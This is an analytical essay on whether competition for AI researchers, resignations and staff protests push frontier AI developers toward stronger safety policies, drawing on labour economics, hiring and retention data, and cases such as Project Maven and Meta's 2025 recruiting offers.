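# How competition for researchers and pressure from staff affect AI companies' safety policies

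## The claim that researchers can push AI companies towards safety

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers and computing power, and also for researchers, because few people know how to train such models well. Some of these researchers fear, for example, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that nobody will be able to control much stronger systems. Several people in the industry have argued that, because companies need these researchers badly, the researchers can push them towards safety by choosing where to work, by leaving, or by protesting from the inside. The evidence on whether this works runs from a staff revolt at Google in 2018 to the letters and resignations of 2026.

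Much of what researchers could push for is voluntary. A developer's safety policy is any rule or practice by which it limits the risks of its models, such as outside testing, a refusal to serve certain uses, or a delayed release. The best-known kind is a published framework. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, issued the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company wrote the policy for itself and can change it. In announcing the third version, Anthropic (2026) explains that the original rested on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make weapons, Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. In May 2025 the company activated one such tier of safeguards, which includes classifiers, programs that screen what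 users type and what the model answers.

### The race to the top

Anthropic also wanted other companies to copy the policy. It calls this a "race to the top", in which developers have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them.

Other companies did copy Anthropic to some extent, though people disagree about how much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the strongest claim in early 2025, when he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. A year later Anthropic made a narrower claim, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks in that time. Meta took 17 months. The essay *Don’t rely on a race to the top* uses that delay to argue that creating pressure to be safer is not the same as getting every relevant developer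 to adopt safe enough practices. By 2026 eleven companies had followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Most of the possible reasons for this copying don't involve employees. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), a commentary on an investing blog, suggests that large labs under similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar documents in parallel. Customers matter too, since companies hurry to fix a model when customers complain that it is unreliable. In its own review of its policy, Anthropic credits the policy with encouraging rivals, but does not explain how and never mentions hiring.

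### The part that runs through staff

Amodei himself makes the link to hiring in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, using the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Anthropic put one of its first teams on it, under the co-founder Chris Olah, and the work had no commercial use for three or four years, but it attracted recruits. Amodei says he tells them, "The other places you didn't go, tell them why you came here." Soon afterwards, by his account, interpretability teams appear elsewhere. Anthropic then loses its advantage and has to invent something else that others are not yet doing, and the hope is that each round will "bid up the importance of doing the right thing".

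In the interview, Amodei describes researchers choosing between job offers. A researcher turns down one company for another and cites the second company's safety work, so the first company starts similar work to attract the next such researcher. The same reasoning should apply to people who resign, and a resignation should if anything hurt the company more, because it loses someone it already relied on. But Amodei doesn't make that claim about resignations, and it needs its own evidence.

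Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gave researchers similar advice in 2019. He told the technology site ZDNet that the best thing they could do was to "vote with their feet" and refuse to work with companies whose outcomes they disagreed with. His reason was that "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Belfield (2020) opens *Activism by the AI Community* with this remark and attributes the early successes of activism in the field partly to the bargaining power that researchers' scarcity gives them.

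Employers rarely say this in public, and the job market has since become tighter. In June 2026 the departures of two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, sent Google's shares down by as much as 7% in a day. Semafor quoted Hassabis calling the job market "ferociously competitive". A Google spokesperson said that a small number of departures would not affect the company's course, but investors thought that losing two people could matter.

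### Exit and voice

The usual terms for the ways researchers can put pressure on a company come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who dislike what an organisation does can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by speaking up, which he called voice.

Jan Leike's move in May 2024 is an example of exit. Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, whose task was to work out how to control future AI systems more powerful than today's. He resigned, said that safety at the company "has taken a backseat to shiny products", and within weeks took a nearly identical job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, read the move as a sign that a commitment to safety might start to count in hiring alongside pay and access to chips. One researcher's move is weak evidence for this,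 even with the other resignations from OpenAI that she mentions.

The standard example of pressure from staff is the protest over Project Maven, a contract between Google and the US Department of Defense. The contract became public in March 2018. In April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles.

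Exit and voice can help each other, since a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could easily find another job. But Hirschman worried that where leaving is easy, the people who care most will leave first and no longer be there to object. Something like this happened at OpenAI when the superalignment team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in the same month as Leike, and the company disbanded the team. Leike's move gave Anthropic a researcher who wanted to work on safety and left OpenAI with one fewer person to argue for it. Whether that makes the industry safer depends on how OpenAI responds to the loss.

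### What has to go right

Staff can change a company's safety policy only if five conditions are met in sequence. First, enough researchers must care about safety. Second, they must act on that concern. Third, the employer must suffer a loss and attribute it to its safety policy. Fourth, it must respond by changing the policy rather than by raising pay or hiring replacements. Fifth, the change must last.

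Some researchers care about safety, and some act on it. Belfield cites a small 2019 survey of British tech workers in which 16% of the people in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers overall. The 16% figure is surprisingly high, but the survey covered AI workers in general, years before the current boom, so it is weak evidence about the few hundred or few thousand people whom frontier developers compete to hire.

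It is harder to tell what employers will conclude from a researcher's move, because people change jobs for several reasons at once and may not give the real one. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers. It named Leike and two former Google researchers, Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby, but gave a safety reason only for Leike. The same article reported that Anthropic's newest models were beating OpenAI's and Google's on important software engineering tests, so an engineer who didn't care about safety also had a good reason to go there. A rival that loses such a person could conclude that it needs either a better safety team or a better coding model.

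Then there is the question of what a concession costs compared with the alternatives. Suppose that N researchers will leave unless the company adopts some policy, that the policy costs C a year, that a raise of p a year would keep each of them, and that replacing each one would cost r a year. A company that looks only at money gives way when

C < N × min(p, r)

that is, when the policy is cheaper than whichever is less expensive, raises or replacements. If twenty people would leave and an extra $5 million each would keep them, the company can settle the matter for $100 million a year. (The figures are invented, though Lazzaro reported pay packages as high as $10 million in 2024.) An interpretability team might well cost less than that. Holding back a flagship model for half a year almost certainly costs more. The inequality leaves out people whom no raise will keep, for whom only r counts,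 and it leaves out the damage when departures reach the newspapers. Even so, it suggests that staff will win cheap measures much more easily than expensive ones.

Concessions to staff may not last, because a company can give way while people are angry and later reverse its decision or do something similar under another name. Within months of the Maven decision, Google employees discovered Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and started another protest letter. Two of them wrote that organising against "the latest dubious project" could not be the only safeguard, and compared the effort to whack-a-mole.

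Pressure from researchers won't necessarily make companies more cautious, because the same argument works equally well if researchers want to build the strongest model instead of caring about safety. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, says that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, some rivals would be delighted and think "this is even good for our recruiting", because people who want to be at the frontier and win would join them. The largest show of staff power at any frontier developer arguably also pushed against caution. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. One board member later accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

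### How to judge a case

Companies change their safety policies often, and employees complain often, so some changes will follow some complaints by chance. Five questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

1. Did the change follow the pressure?
2. Did the employer name the pressure as a reason?
3. What else could explain the change?
4. What did the concession cost?
5. Did it survive?

Amodei's interpretability story gives the claim only moderate support. He says that other companies formed interpretability teams soon after recruits spoke up, but he gives no dates and names no companies, so the order of events rests on his word. He quotes no rival as saying that lost recruits were the reason, and he has an interest in the story because it makes joining Anthropic look good for the whole industry. He also says that some companies were inspired by the research and some were afraid of looking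 less responsible than Anthropic. Either motive could have led companies to form the teams even if they had lost no recruits.

The concession was also modest. A research team with no product costs a company money, but it doesn't stop the company from releasing anything. By contrast, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of its model, Claude, for roughly six months. That was just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences". If a rival had made a sacrifice of that size and said it did so to keep its researchers, the case for staff influence would be far stronger.

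It can take years to find out whether a concession will last, and even Anthropic, which started the race, loosened its rules in the February 2026 version of its policy. The new version separated the steps Anthropic will take whatever others do from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry, and it described many of the new goals as public targets instead of hard commitments. Anthropic gave three reasons: tests could not settle how dangerous a model was, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet some requirements alone. The revision was only partly a retreat, since Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop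 key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

That warning matters for anyone who hopes to change the industry one company at a time, because it implies that a company may drop a commitment if its rivals don't follow. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that all of the labs "succumb to the incentives". GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

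## What a safety-conscious employer is worth to researchers

If a developer has a weaker safety policy than its rivals, some researchers will want extra money to work there. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential, and it applies to anything workers dislike about a job, such as night shifts or a risk of injury. A large differential gives the company a financial reason to copy a more careful rival even if nobody protests, but if the differential is small, the company can pay it and keep its policy. The strength of this incentive therefore depends on how much pay researchers would give up for a more safety-conscious employer. The best experiments on this kind of question used data-entry workers, so their results may not apply to AI researchers.

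### The researcher's choice and the company's

Suppose a researcher has job offers from two developers. Company A has the stricter safety policy, company B has the looser one, and the jobs are otherwise alike. Call the yearly pay w_A and w_B, and let v_i be the yearly pay that this researcher, number i, would give up to work under A's policy instead of B's. She chooses A when

w_A + v_i ≥ w_B

If A offers $1 million and B offers $1.2 million, a researcher whose v_i is $250,000 goes to A, and one whose v_i is $150,000 goes to B. (These dollar figures are invented, like all the others in the model.)

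v_i depends on the difference a researcher sees between the two employers, so someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can still have a v_i near zero if she doubts that A's policy would help or expects A to drop it. The difference shrinks when A loosens its rules or B tightens its own. On this reasoning, Anthropic's revision of its policy in February 2026 made hiring slightly easier for its rivals. v_i can also be negative, because some researchers regard a delayed release as a nuisance. Karnofsky's remark that rivals would welcome an Anthropic slowdown implies that there are quite a few such researchers.

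Now take B's side. Suppose that B wants N researchers who would go to A at equal pay, and that a premium of v* a year is just enough to bring them over. These are the marginal researchers, the ones for whom a small change in pay or policy decides the matter. B can pay them the premium, which costs N × v* a year. Or it can adopt A's policy, which costs C a year and removes the reason for the premium. If B only wants to save money, it adopts the policy when

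N × v* > C

This is the earlier comparison between a concession and a raise, except that the raise now has a definite size, which is whatever the policy is worth to the people B wants. (It also assumes that B can't replace them more cheaply.)

Suppose there are 300 marginal researchers and the premium is $200,000. B would then pay $60 million a year to keep its weak policy. An outside testing programme that costs $20 million is cheaper, so B would adopt it. If delaying a flagship model would cost $500 million, B would pay the premium and release the model on time. The delay would be worth it only if the premium reached almost $1.7 million per researcher or the number of marginal researchers rose to 2,500.

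B's bill could be larger than this if it can't pay the premium only to the people who demand it. Suppose it employs 1,500 researchers, and a raise for only 300 of them would make the rest resentful. Giving everyone $200,000 would cost $300 million, which is a much stronger reason to change the policy but still not enough to justify the delay. Companies seem to worry about this. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported that when Meta made huge offers to Anthropic's staff in 2025, Amodei declined to match them because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

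But B can copy only the parts of A's policy that lower v* the most per dollar, and those will be the parts that researchers notice and like. A candidate can ask about a famous interpretability team or a published framework at her interview, but she is much less likely to hear about a model that the company quietly held back for two months. So even where competition for staff works, it will tend to produce visible safety work, and some of the most useful precautions are not very visible.

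### Sorting

The model treats v* as fixed, but it changes as people move between employers. Workers who value something most tend to gather at the employer that offers it, and this sorting can remove most of the pressure on B.

Suppose the market consists of 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would give up $500,000 a year for A's policy and 800 would give up only $20,000. At first they are spread across both companies, and B has to worry about losing the 200. After a few years of hiring, all 200 work at A. B now recruits from the other 800, and to win 300 of them it needs a premium of only $20,000 each, or $6 million in total. That no longer justifies even the $20 million testing programme. B has lost nearly all of its financial reason to be careful, even though no researcher has become less worried about AI.

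Both companies may be happy with this. A gets committed people for less than B would have to pay them, and B gets people who don't mind its policy. The industry ends up with a stable split between one careful developer and one careless one, rather than a race to the top. Hirschman worried that the people who care most leave first and take their complaints with them, and here they also take their bargaining power.

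Sorting would slow down if A ran out of jobs, but Anthropic, the obvious candidate for A, has increased its research and engineering staff by about 152% a year since 2022, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent, new data shows*). Anthropic also does some of the sorting itself. In *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an article that the venture capital firm SignalFire produced with an Anthropic recruiter, the recruiter says that every candidate has a culture interview and that Anthropic is comfortable turning away excellent people who don't share its mission. Presumably many of them then work for other employers.

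In practice the sorting will never be complete. Some people who care about safety will stay at B because they like their team, would lose unvested equity, or think they can do more good there. An event such as a serious accident caused by one of B's models can also raise v_i among people who had hardly thought about safety. And if the researchers who care most about safety were also the best ones, B could not make do with the rest. Some of the experimental evidence is relevant to that last possibility.

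### What workers have given up in experiments

Nobody can randomly assign safety policies to AI companies and see who applies, but economists have run similar experiments with ordinary employers. They varied what job applicants heard about the employer's social responsibility, meaning its charitable or environmental efforts.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two experiments of this kind on online job sites. In the first, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do tiny tasks for small sums, and offered a one-minute job interpreting an image. She asked workers for the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents. A random draw then set the payment, and only workers whose minimum was low enough did the job and received that amount, so exaggerating didn't help. The 342 workers who read about the company's donations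 to charity before answering asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the other 92 asked for 15.8 cents.

That is a discount of about 12%, but it is uncertain, because a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in sixteen even if the message had no effect. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed most of this difference. Only about 23 people in the comparison group had perfect ratings, though, which is too few to conclude that the best workers care the most.

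The second experiment used larger sums. A real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site where freelancers bid for work, and some of the 79 bidders read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73, 44% less than the $131 average among the other bidders. A few very high bids account for a good part of this gap. It was $49 after Burbano adjusted for the workers' characteristics, and roughly $30 once she also left out the extreme bids. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, and she could not separate the two effects.

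The start-up got its discount by stating good intentions. If researchers responded in the same way, B could write a paragraph about responsibility and skip the testing programme. That probably wouldn't work for long, because researchers, unlike most freelancers, can ask former colleagues what a company is really like. Still, the result suggests that employers should try a statement first, since it costs less than a testing programme.

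Burbano also asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they had interpreted the message. Those who took the donations as a sign that the company was trustworthy and would treat its workers well tended to ask for less money. Whether the donations made them feel good mattered less. Researchers might likewise prefer a company with strict safety rules partly because they expect it to keep its promises to staff as well. In that case, a rival could win them back by offering better contracts, without changing its safety policy.

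In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) ran a larger experiment to measure who applies for a job. They set up a working data-entry firm, advertised in 12 American cities, and used data on more than 1,100 job seekers. Each person who answered the advertisement received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Half of the versions of the email also included four sentences explaining that the firm served some charitable clients and charged them only what the work cost. The higher wage raised applications by about 32%, and the four sentences raised them by about 24%.

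If applications rise linearly with pay, the four sentences increased applications as much as a raise of $3 an hour, or 27% of the lower wage, would have. Of the results here, this is the closest to a direct estimate of v_i. It probably overstates the effect on which job people would finally take, because sending an application takes very little effort.

The firm in this experiment gained mainly from attracting better workers, not from a lower wage bill. The people who applied after reading the extra sentences worked faster and made fewer mistakes, and each unit of output cost roughly a quarter less to produce. Hedblom and his co-authors estimate that a company with more than 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on social responsibility, or about $2,400 per worker, and still come out ahead. The wage model leaves this benefit out, and at a frontier developer it might matter more than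 the payroll, since so much depends on a few excellent people. If good researchers are drawn to careful companies, B loses more than N × v* when they go elsewhere. But one of the tasks was counting potholes in street photographs, and accuracy at that is very different from a talent for training models.

### Evidence from wages

The jobs in these experiments lasted minutes or days, so evidence from whole careers is also useful. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026) uses official Swedish records that link workers to their employers, and finds that people earn significantly less in firms and sectors that are better for the environment. An earlier version of the paper (2022) put the gap at about 9%. Krueger, Metzger and Wu decided which sectors counted as sustainable by asking survey participants to classify 95 of them, as they explained in the economics publication ProMarket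 (2021).

Comparing average wages could mislead, because clean and dirty industries hire different kinds of people. The economists therefore also compared what the same workers earned before and after switching employers. According to a 2025 summary by Krueger and colleagues, the wage gap is especially clear among white-collar workers and those with high cognitive skills, and it has widened over time. This gives some hope that AI researchers would also accept lower pay to work for a safety-conscious employer. But people don't switch jobs at random, and someone who takes a pay cut to join a greener firm may have wanted shorter hours.

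Nine percent of a $2 million salary is $180,000, which is close to the invented premium in the model. I wouldn't treat that as confirmation, since the real premium could be larger or smaller. A researcher on $2 million can give up $180,000 without changing how she lives, so she may be willing to give up a larger share of her pay than a Swedish office worker. But frontier developers differ less from each other than a recycling firm differs from a coal mine. They all claim to take safety seriously and build the same kind of product, and researchers disagree about which of them is the safest. If a researcher sees little difference between them, her v_i will be small however much she cares about safety.

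### What AI workers say about leaving

Evidence from AI workers is thinner. The most recent comes from August 2026, when Nolan interviewed three current and two former employees of Google DeepMind about why so many of their colleagues were leaving. They mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration about Google's place in the AI race, falling morale, and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. Safety wasn't among the reasons they gave. Five people are too few to generalize from, and departing colleagues may not have told them everything.

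The 2019 British survey that Belfield cites is older but broader. It found that 16% of AI workers had left a company over products they thought harmful. In the model's terms, they cared more about avoiding those products than about what they lost by leaving. But we can't tell from the survey result how much they lost. Some may have gone straight to a better-paid job, in which case even a tiny v_i would have been enough to make them leave. Others may have disliked a product just as much but stayed because they needed the money.

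A better survey would have researchers at frontier developers choose between pairs of hypothetical job offers that differ in pay and safety policies, and estimate v_i from their choices. No such survey seems to be public.

### Where researchers actually go

Another way to gauge which employers people prefer is to count job moves instead of relying on what people say. The most widely quoted count comes from SignalFire (2025), which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire isn't a neutral observer of the job market, because it invests in AI start-ups and uses the database behind the report to help them recruit, though it doesn't list Anthropic among its notable investments.

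SignalFire's database follows more than 650 million people, and the retention figures rely on public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and sometimes don't update. SignalFire gives no counts behind the two ratios, so eight to one could mean 400 moves against 50, or 16 against 2. Moves between OpenAI and Anthropic may also be a small part of Anthropic's hiring. OpenAI was not on the list when The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, ranked the companies from which Anthropic hires most. Google came first, followed by Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks.

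SignalFire hasn't updated these ratios. Its August 2025 follow-up, *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, left the newer AI labs out of its long-term retention rankings because they were too young. The firm's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), covers the labs' staffing but not moves between them. (It found that 9.2% of the labs' employees work in recruiting and human resources, a higher share than at the big technology companies.) The newer numbers come from Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

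| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | People hired per person who left (Zeki, in Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | not given |

The hiring ratios are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind's ratio was down from about 12 in the spring of 2023.

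### How much of this is growth?

Anthropic leads in every column, but fast growth would produce some of that lead even if its staff were no more loyal than anyone else's. If two companies each lose 10% of their people every year, and one grows by 30% while the other grows by 150%, the first hires 4 people for each one who leaves and the second hires 16. The measurements are also unreliable. SignalFire's follow-up found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta added engineers only two to three times as fast as they lost them, while Zeki reported a ratio of 22 for Anthropic. SignalFire and Zeki count different jobs, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

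Growth affects the eight-to-one and eleven-to-one ratios as well, and it is possible to estimate roughly by how much. Imagine that engineers have no preference between employers. The same share of each company's engineers leaves every year, and they fill vacancies wherever there are vacancies. Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic then depend on OpenAI's number of engineers multiplied by Anthropic's vacancies, and moves in the other direction depend on Anthropic's number of engineers multiplied by OpenAI's vacancies. Dividing the first by the second gives

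(moves from OpenAI to Anthropic) / (moves back) = (Anthropic's hiring rate) / (OpenAI's hiring rate)

where the hiring rate is the number of people hired in a year per existing engineer. If Zeki's growth figures stand in for the hiring rates, the expected ratio is 152/97, or about 1.6 to 1. For DeepMind it is 152/27, or about 5.6 to 1.

So growth could explain about half of the more striking DeepMind ratio, but much less of the OpenAI ratio. OpenAI's engineers still chose Anthropic about five times as often as we would expect from growth alone. This calculation is crude because it mixes two sources and different years, and assumes that SignalFire compared numbers of moves. It also overstates the effect of growth, since a company like DeepMind also hires to replace people who leave. Even so, something besides growth probably drew people from OpenAI to Anthropic.

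### Other reasons to prefer Anthropic

Safety could explain Anthropic's appeal over OpenAI, which lost its superalignment team. But SignalFire's 2025 report instead credits researchers' autonomy, flexible working, little emphasis on job titles, and the popularity of Claude among developers, who like to work on products they use. It also points out that Anthropic was the sought-after new start-up, and people tend to move to those anyway.

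The article with the Anthropic recruiter, published two months later, puts the company's mission first. But promoting the company is part of a recruiter's job, and the mission, helping the world get through the arrival of AI safely, covers much more than the safety policy. The article also reports that 88% of candidates for technical jobs accept Anthropic's offers, compared with 95% for sales and similar jobs. If safety were the main attraction, one would not expect salespeople to accept more often than engineers, though engineers may have more offers to choose from.

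The retention figures have the same problem. They cover staff who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was at most about two years old then, and early employees of a start-up whose value is climbing have a financial reason to stay. DeepMind, which had no such shares to offer, kept 78% of its people, only two points fewer than Anthropic. For many OpenAI employees, the two-year window included the attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which may have led some to leave. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted that the start-ups' short histories and small staffs make their retention hard to judge.

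People who leave DeepMind also don't seem to be looking for the employer with the strictest safety policy. In the year to August 2026, 25% of them went to Anthropic, but more went to Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%) combined. Meta was slower than other developers to copy Anthropic's framework.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a company changes its safety policy and nothing else. If researchers highly valued the old commitments, loosening them should have made it harder to hire. Nothing in Zeki's figures suggests that it did, but the figures don't separate the months before the revision from the months after it. In June, the Nobel laureate John Jumper also left DeepMind for Anthropic, soon followed by two of his colleagues. However, the revision was only a partial retreat, and Anthropic may still have looked like the safest choice available.

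These numbers would give a manager at DeepMind little reason to think the company needs a stricter safety policy. She would more likely look at pay or at the rules on publishing research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says that DeepMind's hiring got worse around the same time. The timing doesn't prove that the embargo drove people away. But researchers had joined DeepMind largely to do open-ended science, and they plainly value open publishing, so the company appears to have put secrecy ahead of keeping them happy.

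## Pay, equity and the prestige of building the strongest models

Besides pay, a safety policy and freedom to publish, researchers want equity and capability prestige from an employer, and either can outweigh a preference for safety. Equity is the shares or options that companies give their staff. Capability prestige is the standing a researcher gains from working on the strongest models, with the most computing power and the best colleagues.

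### What a researcher loses by leaving

Equity usually vests over several years, meaning that employees come to own it gradually. A new researcher may get a large grant, but if she leaves early she loses the part that hasn't vested, so she has a reason to stay even if she has come to dislike how the company works.

Suppose she works at company B, the one with the looser safety policy, and is thinking of moving to company A for the next T years. Let E be the unvested equity she would lose at B, G the equity that A would give her over those years, and s_i the yearly pay she would give up for B's greater prestige. The earlier wage model counted only pay and v_i, her yearly valuation of A's policy. Now she moves when

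T × (w_A + v_i) + G ≥ T × (w_B + s_i) + E

Say she has $5 million of unvested equity, which vests evenly over four years, and a v_i of $200,000. Pay and prestige are the same at both companies, and A offers no shares. Over four years A's policy is worth $800,000 to her, so moving would leave her $4.2 million worse off. She would have to value the policy at $1.25 million a year before she left. If B also has the better model, and she would give up $150,000 a year to work on it, then only $50,000 a year remains of her preference for A, although she is as worried about AI as before. (These figures are invented too.)

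Waiting doesn't make it much easier for her to leave, because each year at B brings her another $1.25 million, so she stays until the last instalment. If B keeps giving her new grants, leaving will always mean giving up money.

A can solve the problem by giving her $4.2 million of its own shares. Equity therefore protects B less against rich rivals than against poor ones, and a university or government institute could hardly compete for her at all.

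OpenAI has used equity in this way against a rival that made safety its selling point. After Sutskever left OpenAI, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only declared goal is to build a safe system more intelligent than people. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity of $20 million or more, to stop them from joining him. The offers don't prove that OpenAI was paying anyone to overlook safety, because some of these staff may simply have wanted to work with Sutskever.

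DeepMind reportedly relied on contracts instead. According to Nolan, it barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months after they left, while still paying their normal salaries. These researchers still lost prestige, because they missed up to a year of work in a field that changes every few months.

### Meta's offers in 2025

The largest test of how well money attracts researchers came in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, listed the people he wanted and visited some of them at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup.

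Altman publicized the offers in June, when he said on a podcast that Meta was offering many of his staff "like $100 million signing bonuses" and even more in yearly pay (Fortune, 2025). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest", according to Shibu (2025). The technology writer M.G. Siegler reproduced a fuller version of the remarks, in which Bosworth said that "the market's hot. It's not that hot", and that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium.

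The dispute was mostly about the form of the payments. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* relays reporting by Wired that $100 million was the total first-year pay in some larger multi-year deals. The largest packages reached $300 million over four years. In late August, however, Fortune (2025) wrote that multiple sources had confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million as well. Either way, Meta offered a few people far more than researchers normally earn, even at Meta, where the median research scientist made around $400,000 a year.

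Many people accepted Meta's offers. In late June, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) named Jiahui Yu and Shuchao Bi among the recruits. Altman had said shortly before that Zuckerberg's offers had failed. *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (Sternlicht, 2025) noted that this now looked at least partly wrong. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, followed. Ruoming Pang left Apple for a package reportedly worth more than $200 million. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, after agreeing to buy the venture capital firm he had co-founded. Gross left a company devoted to safety for a developer that had been slow to publish a safety framework, though he may have had many reasons for moving.

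Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these recruits stayed. SignalFire's 64% two-year retention rate for Meta covers only people who joined years before them.

Altman, like Amodei, said he would not match Meta's offers, but Bosworth claimed that OpenAI was making counteroffers. Bosworth had an obvious reason to say so, though his claim fits with what OpenAI had done to keep people from joining Sutskever. Anthropic's refusal looks firmer because Amodei put it in a message to all staff, as Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* reports, and because new recruits can't bargain either, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as "what you're offered is what you get".

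### The people who said no

Burleigh (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* that, according to Amodei, many of his employees had turned Meta down and some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Amodei also said that Meta had recruited fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, though "not for lack of trying".

If that is right, it is some of the best evidence that researchers can resist financial offers. Somebody who refuses $100 million a year for the sake of safety has a v_i hundreds of times larger than the one in the example. If B needed only twenty such people, paying them enough to come would cost $2 billion a year. Even delaying a flagship model, at $500 million, would cost much less.

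It isn't clear, though, that they refused because of safety concerns. Fortune contacted several people who had reportedly turned down huge packages, and none would talk. Amodei gave no names or numbers, and his account makes his company look good. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, also declined to match poaching offers, and AMD doesn't recruit people with promises about AI safety. Some leaders in her position said they had kept their best people without matching offers. Apparently a good team and interesting work can keep people at many kinds of company.

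A refusal may also be temporary. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package that reportedly included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, but he joined Meta a few months later.

Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to refuse. Investors valued the company at about $170 billion in the summer of 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, almost nine times as much. Unvested shares worth $12 million in 2025, which an employee would have forfeited by leaving then, would have been worth roughly $100 million at the 2026 valuation, or somewhat less because Anthropic issued new shares in between. Nobody could be sure of that increase in advance, but staff had good reason to be hopeful.

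Wealth can also make researchers less responsive to higher pay. A researcher who already owns $20 million can buy nearly everything she wants, so another $100 million may matter less to her than whom she works with or whether she approves of the product. As pay rises, more researchers become rich enough to follow their convictions, and some of the refusals in 2025 probably came from people in this position.

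Amodei suspected that Meta's offers were sorting people by their commitment to a mission. Fortune (2025) reported that he asked on a podcast whether Meta was getting the people who were "most mission aligned". He meant this as a jab at Meta, but such sorting would also weaken Meta's financial reason to change its policies.

### Do weak safety records hurt hiring?

Meta is a reasonable test of whether a weak safety record makes it harder for developers to hire and keep staff, since it adopted a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Its overall hiring doesn't show much damage. In SignalFire figures that OODA Loop reported in 2025, Meta hired 2.07 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.68 at Anthropic and only 1.17 at Google, although DeepMind had adopted a framework long before Meta did. Google's low ratio probably reflects its size and slower growth, so these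 figures can't rule out a small effect on Meta, but they make a large one unlikely, at least among ordinary engineers.

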